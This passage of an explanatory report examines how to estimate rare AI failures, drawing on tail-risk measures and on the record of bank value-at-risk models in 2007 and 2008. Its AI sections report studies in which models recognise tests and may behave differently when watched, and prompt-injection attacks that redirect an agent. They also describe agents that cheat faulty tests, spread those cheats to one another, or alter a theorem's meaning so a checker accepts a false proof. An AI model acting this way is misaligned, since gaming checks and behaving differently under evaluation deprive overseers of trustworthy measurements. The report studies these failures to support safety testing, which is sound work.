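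Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify records of its work as tests or real use. The copies labeled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If GPT-5.2 misbehaved only when it did not detect a test, traditional tests would miss nearly all of its misbehavior, but simulated conversations would measure close to the true rate.

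Realistic replays are harder to build for agents that use tools, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses. A judge shown a simulated record of Astra's work beside the original mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. Among tasks where neither Astra nor Sol showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness does not explain its better record.

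Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra said it was aware of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it observed were not substantial evidence either way.

Reading a model's reasoning can also miss unstated awareness of being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 does not always state this awareness. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on its behavior had so far been modest.

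### What a limit on the shift guarantees

A tester who cannot match the inputs exactly may still be able to limit how much they differ. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the test, q(x) its probability in use, and f(x) the chance that it causes a failure. If q(x)/p(x), called the density ratio, is never more than K, then

failure rate in use = Σ q(x) f(x) ≤ K × Σ p(x) f(x) = K × failure rate in the test

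If no input is more than 100 times as likely in use as in the test, a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ in the test guarantees a rate of at most 10⁻³ in use. Certifying a rate of 10⁻³ in use therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, instead of the 3,000 needed when test inputs match use.

CVaR extends this guarantee to losses of any size. Suppose each input always causes the same loss. The most harmful shift with a limit of 100 makes the worst inputs 100 times as likely, until their probabilities add up to 1. This uses exactly the worst 1% of the test distribution, so the new average loss is the CVaR at 99%. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives the general form:

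CVaR at level β = the highest average loss under any q with q(x)/p(x) ≤ 1/(1−β)

Chow and colleagues used a version of this result to argue for training on CVaR. In the earlier comparison, a shift of this size could raise each system's mean loss from 0.1 to its CVaR at 99%, which is 1 for system A and 10 for system B.

For B, this assumes that a few bad queries cause all the losses. If every query carries the same risk, changing the mix of queries has no effect. A tester concerned only with such changes should therefore average the loss over answers before taking the CVaR over queries.

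*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of a given size. A bound on the CVaR at 99% therefore limits the average loss for every group that makes up at least 1% of the test distribution, even if nobody has identified the group.

A tester who knows what can change may get a much tighter bound. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) lets the user choose which variables may shift and which stay fixed. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 queries overall, and the worst language, which accounts for 10% of queries, has a failure rate of 5 in 100,000. If only the mix of languages can change, the overall failure rate cannot exceed 5 in 100,000, even if everyone switches to that language.

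The limit on the density ratio is hard to justify. If some kind of query never appeared in the test, the test data can't show how much more common it could be in use. Attackers can exceed almost any limit. If ordinary users type a password once in a trillion prompts, as in the earlier example, an attacker who sends only that password creates a density ratio of a trillion.

Limiting the attackers' share of traffic can still help. If they send at most 0.1% of queries and the limit of 100 holds for everyone else, the overall failure rate is at most about 0.2%, even if every attack succeeds. This bound is useful for harms that add up, but not for a catastrophe that a single success could cause. Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's chances. The security company Gray Swan tested whether malicious instructions hidden in other content could redirect Astra. Averaged over scenarios, it estimated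 an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Adjusting the system as losses arrive

Instead of assuming a limit on the shift, a developer can keep adjusting the system in response to its losses. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, extended their earlier filter for toxic answers so that the threshold λ, the machine score above which it blocks an answer, changes over time. After each round, the system observes the loss R and calculates

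s = c + (R − c)⁺ / (1−β)

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula averages this quantity, with c as the current estimate of the quantile. The system then changes λ by −γ(s − α), where α is the target CVaR and γ is the step size. It also moves c towards the value that would have given the lowest total so far.

For example, let β be 85%, α be 0.1, γ be 0.05 and c be 0.05. A harmless answer raises the threshold by 0.0025. An answer with a toxicity of 0.8 lowers it by about 0.25, which cancels the effect of 99 harmless answers.

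Chen and colleagues proved that after T rounds, the CVaR of the losses that occurred is at most α + C/√T, where C is a constant. The proof does not assume that losses are independent or come from a fixed distribution, and it holds even if an adversary sees the threshold before choosing the loss. In tests with Llama 3.2 3B, the method kept the CVaR at 85% close to its target of 0.1 even as the researchers selected increasingly toxic answers. A fixed threshold chosen from the first 1,000 samples kept the CVaR well below the target by blocking much more. The experiment shows that the method avoids excessive blocking, but because the fixed threshold also met the target, it does not show that the method works when a fixed threshold has become unsafe.

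The guarantee covers the whole run, not any particular day or answer, and it can take a very long time to become useful. For losses between 0 and 1, the constants in the proof imply that the possible excess over the target falls to 0.01 after about 2.3 million rounds at the 85% level and 66 billion at the 99% level. The method settled much faster in the experiments.

The method also requires the system to observe the loss in every round and to have a safe fallback, such as refusing to answer. It adjusts only after harm has happened, so it cannot prevent a first catastrophe. The guarantee can still hold when a catastrophe occurs, because a single round with a loss of 1 adds at most 0.0001 to the 99% CVaR over a million rounds.

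### A million copies with the same weakness

Failures may not be independent even if the test inputs exactly match those in use. Suppose a developer runs a million copies of a model. In one case, each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each day. In the other, there is a one-in-a-million chance each day of an event that makes all the copies fail together. Both cases have an expected one failure a day.

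| Measure, per day | Separate failures | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9999% |
| Chance of at least ten failures | 1 in 9 million | 1 in a million |
| CVaR at 99% of the number of failures | 4.4 | 100 |
| Chance that every copy fails | practically zero | 1 in a million |

The shared trigger is much more dangerous if society can cope with a few failures but not with a million at once. It is also much harder to detect. If failures were independent, one day without failures across all million copies would show, with 95% confidence, that each copy's daily failure rate is at most three in a million. For a trigger that affects every copy, that day is only one observation, and even a full year without failures would show only that the trigger's daily chance is at most 0.8%, at the same confidence.

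Weaker dependence also matters at this scale. If the correlation between any two of n copies' failures is ρ, the failure rate observed in one day is about as precise as a rate observed across n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent copies. For a million copies and a correlation of 0.001, that is about 1,000 independent copies.

Copies of a language model can fail together for many reasons. They share weights, may receive the same faulty update and can read the same malicious web page. The model that behaves normally until 2032 is an extreme case, because every copy would reach that date at the same time.

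### Agents that copy one another

Failures can also spread between agents that see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent that passed the faulty test had cheated, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

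In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent saw the work of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison may exaggerate the influence of neighbors, because agents did not get cheating neighbors at random and seeing honest agents fail also encouraged cheating. Experiments in which Vaid changed only the record that agents saw provide stronger evidence.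 In one, adding a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

The effect did not appear in every model or on every problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, so those experiments do not show how often a first cheat would arise in ordinary work.

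Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One found a way to change the meaning of a theorem's symbols so that the checker accepted a trivial proof. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

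It can be hard to tell whether failures spread from one agent to another or have a shared cause. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an incident in which agents exchanged exploits on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

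If each cheat causes r further cheats on average, and r is below 1, one initial cheat leads to an average of 1/(1−r) cheats in total, including the first. That is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. When r is above 1, cheating can spread through much of the network. Testing agents in isolation can show how often the first cheat occurs but not the value of r, so it isn't enough to forecast the total.

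### Measurements that could settle the question

A developer could measure how much inputs have shifted by training a classifier on equal numbers of test and real queries to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a query probability s of coming from real use, the estimated density ratio is s/(1−s), so a ratio of 100 corresponds to s of about 0.99. The results would show whether a limit of 100 is realistic for common kinds of query, but not for kinds missing from the classifier's data. Developers could also publish separate figures for errors caused by the inputs and by the simulated environment, especially when a new model has tools that its predecessor lacked.

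A tester could measure the effect of evaluation awareness by running the same tasks with and without clues that they are a test. If the failure rates differ, she should not apply the results of recognizable tests to real use.

Daily failure counts can reveal dependence among copies. If rare failures are independent and their rate is steady, the variance of the daily count is about equal to its mean. With an average of 100 failures a day, the standard deviation should be about 10, so a standard deviation of 50 would point to shared causes or a changing rate. The counts can reveal only shared causes that have already produced failures. A shared trigger with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each day would take about 2,700 years, on average, to occur for the first time.

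Developers whose agents work together could repeat Vaid's experiments on the tasks those agents perform. In a setting where failures can do no harm, they could plant one failure in each of a random half of the teams and count the additional failures compared with the other half. This would give an estimate of r for each kind of failure, which they could combine with the failure rate of agents working alone.

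## Do tail estimates hold once people act on them? The record in finance

A tail estimate describes a system as it was before anyone used the estimate. A developer who measures a low failure rate may release her model more widely or drop a costly safeguard, and either decision changes the risk she measured. Banks have dealt with this problem since the 1990s, when regulators began to base each bank's required capital on its own estimate of its tail losses.

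### How banks came to report VaR

Large banks adopted value at risk (VaR) in the early 1990s to measure the risk that price changes posed to their trading portfolios, according to *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014). In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, made 99% VaR the basis of its capital rules for these portfolios. VaR reduces thousands of positions to one figure that non-specialists can understand. JP Morgan reported an average daily VaR of $36 million at the 95% level for 1996, which meant that it expected to lose more than roughly $36 million on one trading day in 20.

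The most common method is historical simulation. The bank takes its current positions, works out what they would have gained or lost on each day of the past one to five years, and ranks the results. With 500 days of data, the 99% VaR is roughly the fifth-worst loss.

The rules required banks to estimate the loss over ten days, and most banks multiplied the one-day figure by √10, or about 3.2. This scaling is correct if daily returns are independent and normally distributed with constant volatility, but they are not. In *The Emperor has no Clothes*, Daníelsson (2001) argued that for a one-day VaR of $1 million, a ten-day figure of $1.5 million or $6 million was just as plausible as $3.2 million.

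A bank backtests its VaR by comparing each day's result with the previous day's estimate. A loss larger than the VaR is called an exception. A bank with an accurate 99% VaR would expect about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. The 1996 rules required capital of at least three times the ten-day VaR. This multiplier started rising at the fifth exception in a year and reached four at the tenth. *UBS incurred a VAR breach in Q4* reports that Swiss rules in 2021 still raised the multiplier at the fifth exception.

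A year of daily data is a weak test of whether losses exceed VaR on only 1% of days, as intended. A bank with a correct model has an 11% chance of five or more of these exceptions. A bank whose losses exceed its VaR on 2% of days has a 44% chance of fewer than five.

### When diversification raises VaR

Suppose a bank makes two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing 100. The 95% VaR of each loan is 0, because each is repaid 96% of the time. But the chance that at least one defaults is 7.8%, so the 95% VaR of the two together is 100, which is more than the sum of the separate VaRs. This cannot happen with CVaR. For one loan, losses of 100 make up four-fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so the CVaR is 80. For both loans, the worst 5% consists of a 0.16% chance of losing 200 and a 4.84% chance of losing 100, so the CVaR is 103.2, well below the separate CVaRs' sum of 160.

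*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a measure of risk should have. Doubling every position should double the risk, adding a sum of cash should reduce the risk by that sum, and a portfolio that always does at least as badly as another should have at least as much risk. The fourth, subadditivity, requires that the risk of a combined portfolio never exceed the sum of the separate risks. Value at risk (VaR) has the first three properties but not subadditivity, so a bank that gives each trading desk a VaR limit cannot add those limits to get a limit for the whole bank.

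VaR can even be lower for the more dangerous portfolio. In an example that Daníelsson credits to Marco Avellaneda, a bond costs 100, pays 2 with 99% probability and otherwise loses the 100. An investor who buys 100 independent bonds has a 95% VaR of 106, the loss if three of them default. An investor who puts the same money into a single issuer's bonds has a 95% VaR of −200, a gain, although she has a 1% chance of losing all 10,000. Daníelsson thought the flaw might matter little in practice, since VaR and CVaR rank risky projects the same way far enough into the tail, but he did not know whether 99% was far enough.

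Daníelsson was more concerned that banks could manipulate VaR. Consider a bet that earns 1 on 99.5% of days and loses 1,000 on the others. Its 99% VaR is −1 and its CVaR is 499.5, so a VaR limit would not stop a trader from taking it. He wrote that expected shortfall, the usual name for CVaR in banking, makes such manipulation impossible. This is true of the actual CVaR, but less so of an estimate. If the loss instead occurs on one day in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that a 500-day history doesn't contain it, in which case the bet looks safe on both measures.

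### Optimizing and forecasting the tail

Rockafellar and Uryasev's method, published in 2000, made CVaR practical for choosing a portfolio as well as measuring one. Their formula expresses CVaR as a minimum over a threshold t, so an investor can choose t and her holdings at the same time. Given n scenarios, she minimizes

t + (z₁ + … + zₙ) / (n(1−β))

where each zᵢ must be at least zero and at least the loss in scenario i minus t. If losses are proportional to the holdings, this is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers can solve with thousands of scenarios. Minimizing VaR directly is much harder, because a search can get stuck at a portfolio that only looks best among its neighbors. As with risk-averse training, the investor then needs fresh scenarios to check the CVaR of the portfolio she has chosen.

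In the same year, McNeil and Frey adapted extreme-value theory to markets, where large price changes come in clusters. A curve fitted to several years of losses describes an average day, but risk managers need an estimate for tomorrow. McNeil and Frey first used a GARCH model to forecast each day's volatility from the previous day's forecast and the size of the previous day's surprise. They then divided each day's surprise by its forecast volatility and fitted a generalized Pareto tail to the largest of these scaled losses. Multiplying the fitted quantile by tomorrow's forecast volatility gives tomorrow's VaR, apart from a small adjustment for the expected return. If the fitted 99% quantile is 2.8, the VaR is 2.8% of the portfolio when forecast daily volatility is 1%, and 11.2% when it is 4%.

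Daníelsson compared simpler models on stocks, bonds, currencies and commodities during the 1990s. A normal distribution with changing volatility generally did best at the 95% level, and extreme-value theory did best at 99.9%. No model was reliable throughout. At 99%, the number of exceptions under the normal model ranged from 0.37 to 2.18 times the expected number. O'Brien and Szerszen later used McNeil and Frey's approach to estimate expected shortfall from banks' trading results. Before the financial crisis, the estimates were reasonably close to the average loss on exception days, but during the crisis they were too low.

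### The record in 2007 and 2008

The table combines counts from *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) and *VaR Exceedances at Large Financial Institutions* (Northstar Risk, 2015). Northstar Risk, a risk-software company, compiled its counts from banks' filings. The last figure for the Swiss bank UBS comes from the bank's own report for early 2009 (UBS, 2009).

| Bank | VaR level | Expected per year | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
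|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 3 | 0 | 29 | 25 in the last quarter alone |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 3 | 2 | 9 | 25 |
| Bank of America | 99% | 3 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 13 | 0 | 27 | no figure |
| Morgan Stanley | 95% | 13 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 13 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 13 | 1 | 4 | no figure |

UBS had 16 exceptions in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. Jorion attributes part of the failure to UBS's models, which treated AAA-rated securities built from pools of mortgages like ordinary AAA corporate bonds. When house prices fell, the securities lost value in a way corporate bonds had not, and UBS lost $19 billion on mortgage securities in 2007.

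Before the crisis, the estimates overstated risk. From 2002 to 2006, seven banks in Northstar Risk's data reported 12 exceptions in total, when about 141 were expected. O'Brien and Szerszen also found almost no exceptions before June 2007 in confidential daily data from five large US banks. This was partly because the banks' trading results included fees that the VaR left out. During the crisis, these banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 10% of days, instead of the expected 1%.

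Over the whole period, the exception rate at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%. Those four banks' models would therefore have passed a test of average accuracy, even though nearly all of their exceptions came in the crisis. The banks' VaRs adjusted over months, while their losses changed from day to day. O'Brien and Szerszen also calculated a GARCH-based VaR from each bank's past profits and losses, without using its current positions. During the crisis, its exceptions were fewer than those of the banks' own VaRs and showed little clustering, but there were still too many.

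The number of exceptions measures how accurate a bank's VaR is, not how much risk the bank takes. As Northstar Risk points out, a bank that doubles every position doubles both its VaR and its losses, so it has the same number of exceptions. Lehman Brothers had fewer exceptions than expected in 2007 and went bankrupt the following year. *Exceptions to the rule* concludes that exceptions could not predict which banks would fail. Jorion considers them more informative, noting that Bear Stearns and UBS had the most exceptions among the banks he compared at each level and also suffered the most devastating losses.

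### The move to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee responded in 2016 with a standard that replaces 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall. For a normal distribution the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. For a heavy-tailed distribution expected shortfall is larger, by 11% when the tail index is one-third (Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom). The change therefore requires little extra capital when tails are light and more when they are heavy, if the bank estimates the tail correctly.

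Ten years later, the new standard is still not in force in several major markets:

- **European Union.** The rules are due to apply from January 1, 2027. On June 4, 2026, the European Commission adopted temporary relief measures, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) reports. They include a multiplier that offsets any rise in capital requirements until the end of 2029, according to AFME (2026), a banking industry association. In August, the European Parliament and the Council were still examining the measures, according to the EU's banking regulator, EBA (2026).
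- **United Kingdom.** iason (2026), a consultancy, expects the standardized method to apply in 2027 and banks' internal models to follow in 2028.
- **United States.** Regulators proposed the change from VaR to expected shortfall in March 2026 and took comments until June 18. Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* puts the start date at two calendar quarters after adoption, which rules out 2026.

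So in early December 2026, banks that use their own models in all three places still calculate capital from VaR. Canada, Japan and Switzerland already apply the new standard. Under that standard, supervisors use expected shortfall to set capital, but they still count exceptions against VaR because expected shortfall is harder to check.

### Scoring a forecast of CVaR

One can compare two forecasters by scoring each forecast against what happened and averaging each forecaster's scores. This is fair only if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true value. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if such a score exists. Squared error works for the mean. For the β-quantile of the loss L, one can use the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula minimizes, t + (L − t)⁺/(1−β), because its average is lowest when t is the quantile. CVaR is that lowest average rather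 than the t that produces it, so the same score does not work for CVaR.

Gneiting proved in 2011 that no scoring rule for CVaR alone always gives the correct forecast the best average score. Suppose CVaR is the average loss over the worst half of outcomes. System C always loses 2. System D loses 4 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so both have a CVaR of 2. If a coin toss decides which system runs, the loss is 4 with probability 12.5%, 2 with probability 50% and 0 otherwise, and the worst half averages 2.5. If such a scoring rule existed, a forecast of 2 would score better than 2.5 on both C and D. It would then also score better on the coin toss between them, where 2.5 is correct.

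Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that a forecaster who reports both the quantile and the CVaR can be scored fairly. For positive CVaRs, one such score is

ln e + [t + (L − t)⁺/(1−β)] / e

where t is the forecast quantile and e the forecast CVaR. For any e, the average is lowest when t is the true quantile. The average of the bracket is then the true CVaR, and ln e + CVaR/e is lowest when e equals the CVaR.

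Acerbi and Székely argued in 2014 that elicitability matters for comparing models but not for testing one. In one of their tests, the bank divides the loss on each exception day by that day's forecast CVaR, adds up the results and divides the sum by the expected number of exceptions. The result should be about 1 if the model is accurate. At the 97.5% level, the expected number over 250 days is 6.25. If the forecast CVaR is always 10 and there are eight exceptions with an average loss of 14, the result is 1.79. They found that, for a wide range of tails, a result above about 1.7 is enough to reject a model at the 5% level. CVaR can therefore be backtested, but reaching the same precision takes more data than backtesting VaR, because a few large losses dominate the average.

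### When many banks act on the same model

None of these tests account for the effect of a bank's own response to its estimate. Daníelsson argues that this response helps to produce the losses. Unlike a weather forecast, a risk forecast changes what it predicts, because it leads traders to buy or sell, which moves prices. He compares this to Goodhart's law and concludes that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it.

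His main example is the Russian debt crisis of 1998. Many institutions used similar models and had similar limits. When volatility for some assets rose from 16 to 40, a bank at its VaR limit would have had to sell 60% of its holdings in those assets to stay within the limit. With many sellers and few buyers, prices fell further, which raised volatility and forced more sales. He thinks the crash of 1987 had a similar cause. Many investors followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, which required them to sell as prices fell, and it stopped working when they all tried to sell at once.

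The same mechanism works in reverse when markets are calm. If measured volatility halves, a bank can double its positions without exceeding its VaR limit. In *Perceived and actual risk* (2022), Daníelsson argues that the risk models predict is negatively correlated with the underlying risk. The years before 2007 fit this account. Jorion reports that daily volatility in the US stock market averaged only 0.7% from 2004 to 2006, and that many institutions entered 2007 with high debt.

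Daníelsson also predicted that regulators would have to relax capital rules in a crisis, because banks would otherwise need to raise money at the worst time. In early 2020, the pandemic raised Credit Suisse's VaR by 296% in one quarter. Neither Credit Suisse nor UBS had to hold the extra capital the rules called for, according to finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Wins Breather Over Risk Spike*.

Defenders of risk models reply that the failures of 2007 had more ordinary causes. Jorion points to data that covered only short, calm periods and to errors such as UBS's treatment of mortgage securities, which better models and stress tests could correct. Banks' results also varied widely, whereas one might expect them to have done equally badly if a shared reliance on models had been the main problem. In December 2006, Goldman Sachs noticed that losses on its mortgage desk had exceeded VaR for several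 days in a row. It investigated, reduced its exposure and avoided much of the damage that other banks suffered.

O'Brien and Szerszen question the feedback argument more directly. The five banks' VaRs rose together during the crisis, which is consistent with the argument, but the rise took months, and it is unclear how such slow changes could have forced sudden, simultaneous sales.

This is a good reply for 2007 and 2008. The defenders recommend models that respond faster to changing markets, and a GARCH-based VaR would have worked better for each of the five banks. But if every bank adopted one, their limits would all tighten within days of a shock, which is what Daníelsson fears. The most accurate model for one bank may therefore be dangerous if all banks use it. We cannot tell how large this effect is from the record of exceptions, because models built on calm data would have failed in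 2007 even if nobody had acted on them.

### What carries over to AI

Several of these methods transfer directly to AI. Historical simulation applies old price changes to a bank's new positions, much as OpenAI's deployment simulation applies old user messages to a new model. Both can work well while conditions stay similar, but they omit anything absent from the record. For fairly common failures, a developer could publish a daily 99% quantile and CVaR for the number of harmful answers, count the exceptions and use Fissler and Ziegel's score to compare forecasting methods. The developer would need a reliable judge to count the harmful answers, whereas a bank usually learns its profit or loss by the next day.

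Backtesting works in finance because banks get a new result every trading day and usually survive exceptions, the days when losses exceed the model's estimate. UBS's 16 exceptions in one quarter exposed a bad model, which the bank could then correct. With AI, the first exception anyone observes might be a catastrophic failure. A bank can also limit its losses by limiting the size of its positions. An investor who buys a bond, for example, can lose no more than she paid, but some positions have no such limit. The insurer AIG, which had sold protection against defaults on a huge scale, needed a $170 billion rescue after reporting $15 billion more capital than it required. An AI system that can act freely on the internet is closer to AIG's position than to the bondholder's.

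In one respect, AI estimates are more stable than financial ones. Measuring a model's failure rate does not change its weights, so the rate on a fixed set of inputs stays the same. But the estimate can change how people use the model. Suppose two models each cause a serious failure once in a billion queries, but a developer estimates one in 10 billion for the first and one in 100 million for the second. If she allows each model the number of queries in which she expects one failure, the first gets 10 billion and the second 100 million. She expects two failures in total, but the true expected number is 10.1. Her errors are equal and opposite on a logarithmic scale, but they don't cancel because she allows more queries to the model whose risk she underestimates.

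Many companies relying on the same model, filter or safety test would be the AI counterpart of many banks selling at once. If they all switched to the model that scored best on one safety test, an error in that test would affect all of them together. The banking and AI problems could also combine, since financial firms are adopting AI. In a 2024 column on his website, Models and Risk, Daníelsson argued that AI could either stabilize the financial system or make it riskier, depending partly on how its users respond to one another.

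A developer can measure part of this effect by dividing her test prompts at random into two sets before testing begins. She uses one set to train models and decide on releases, and an outside group keeps the other secret. At first, both sets should give about the same failure rate. If the secret set later gives a rate five times as high as the first, acting on the first set has made its estimate five times too low.
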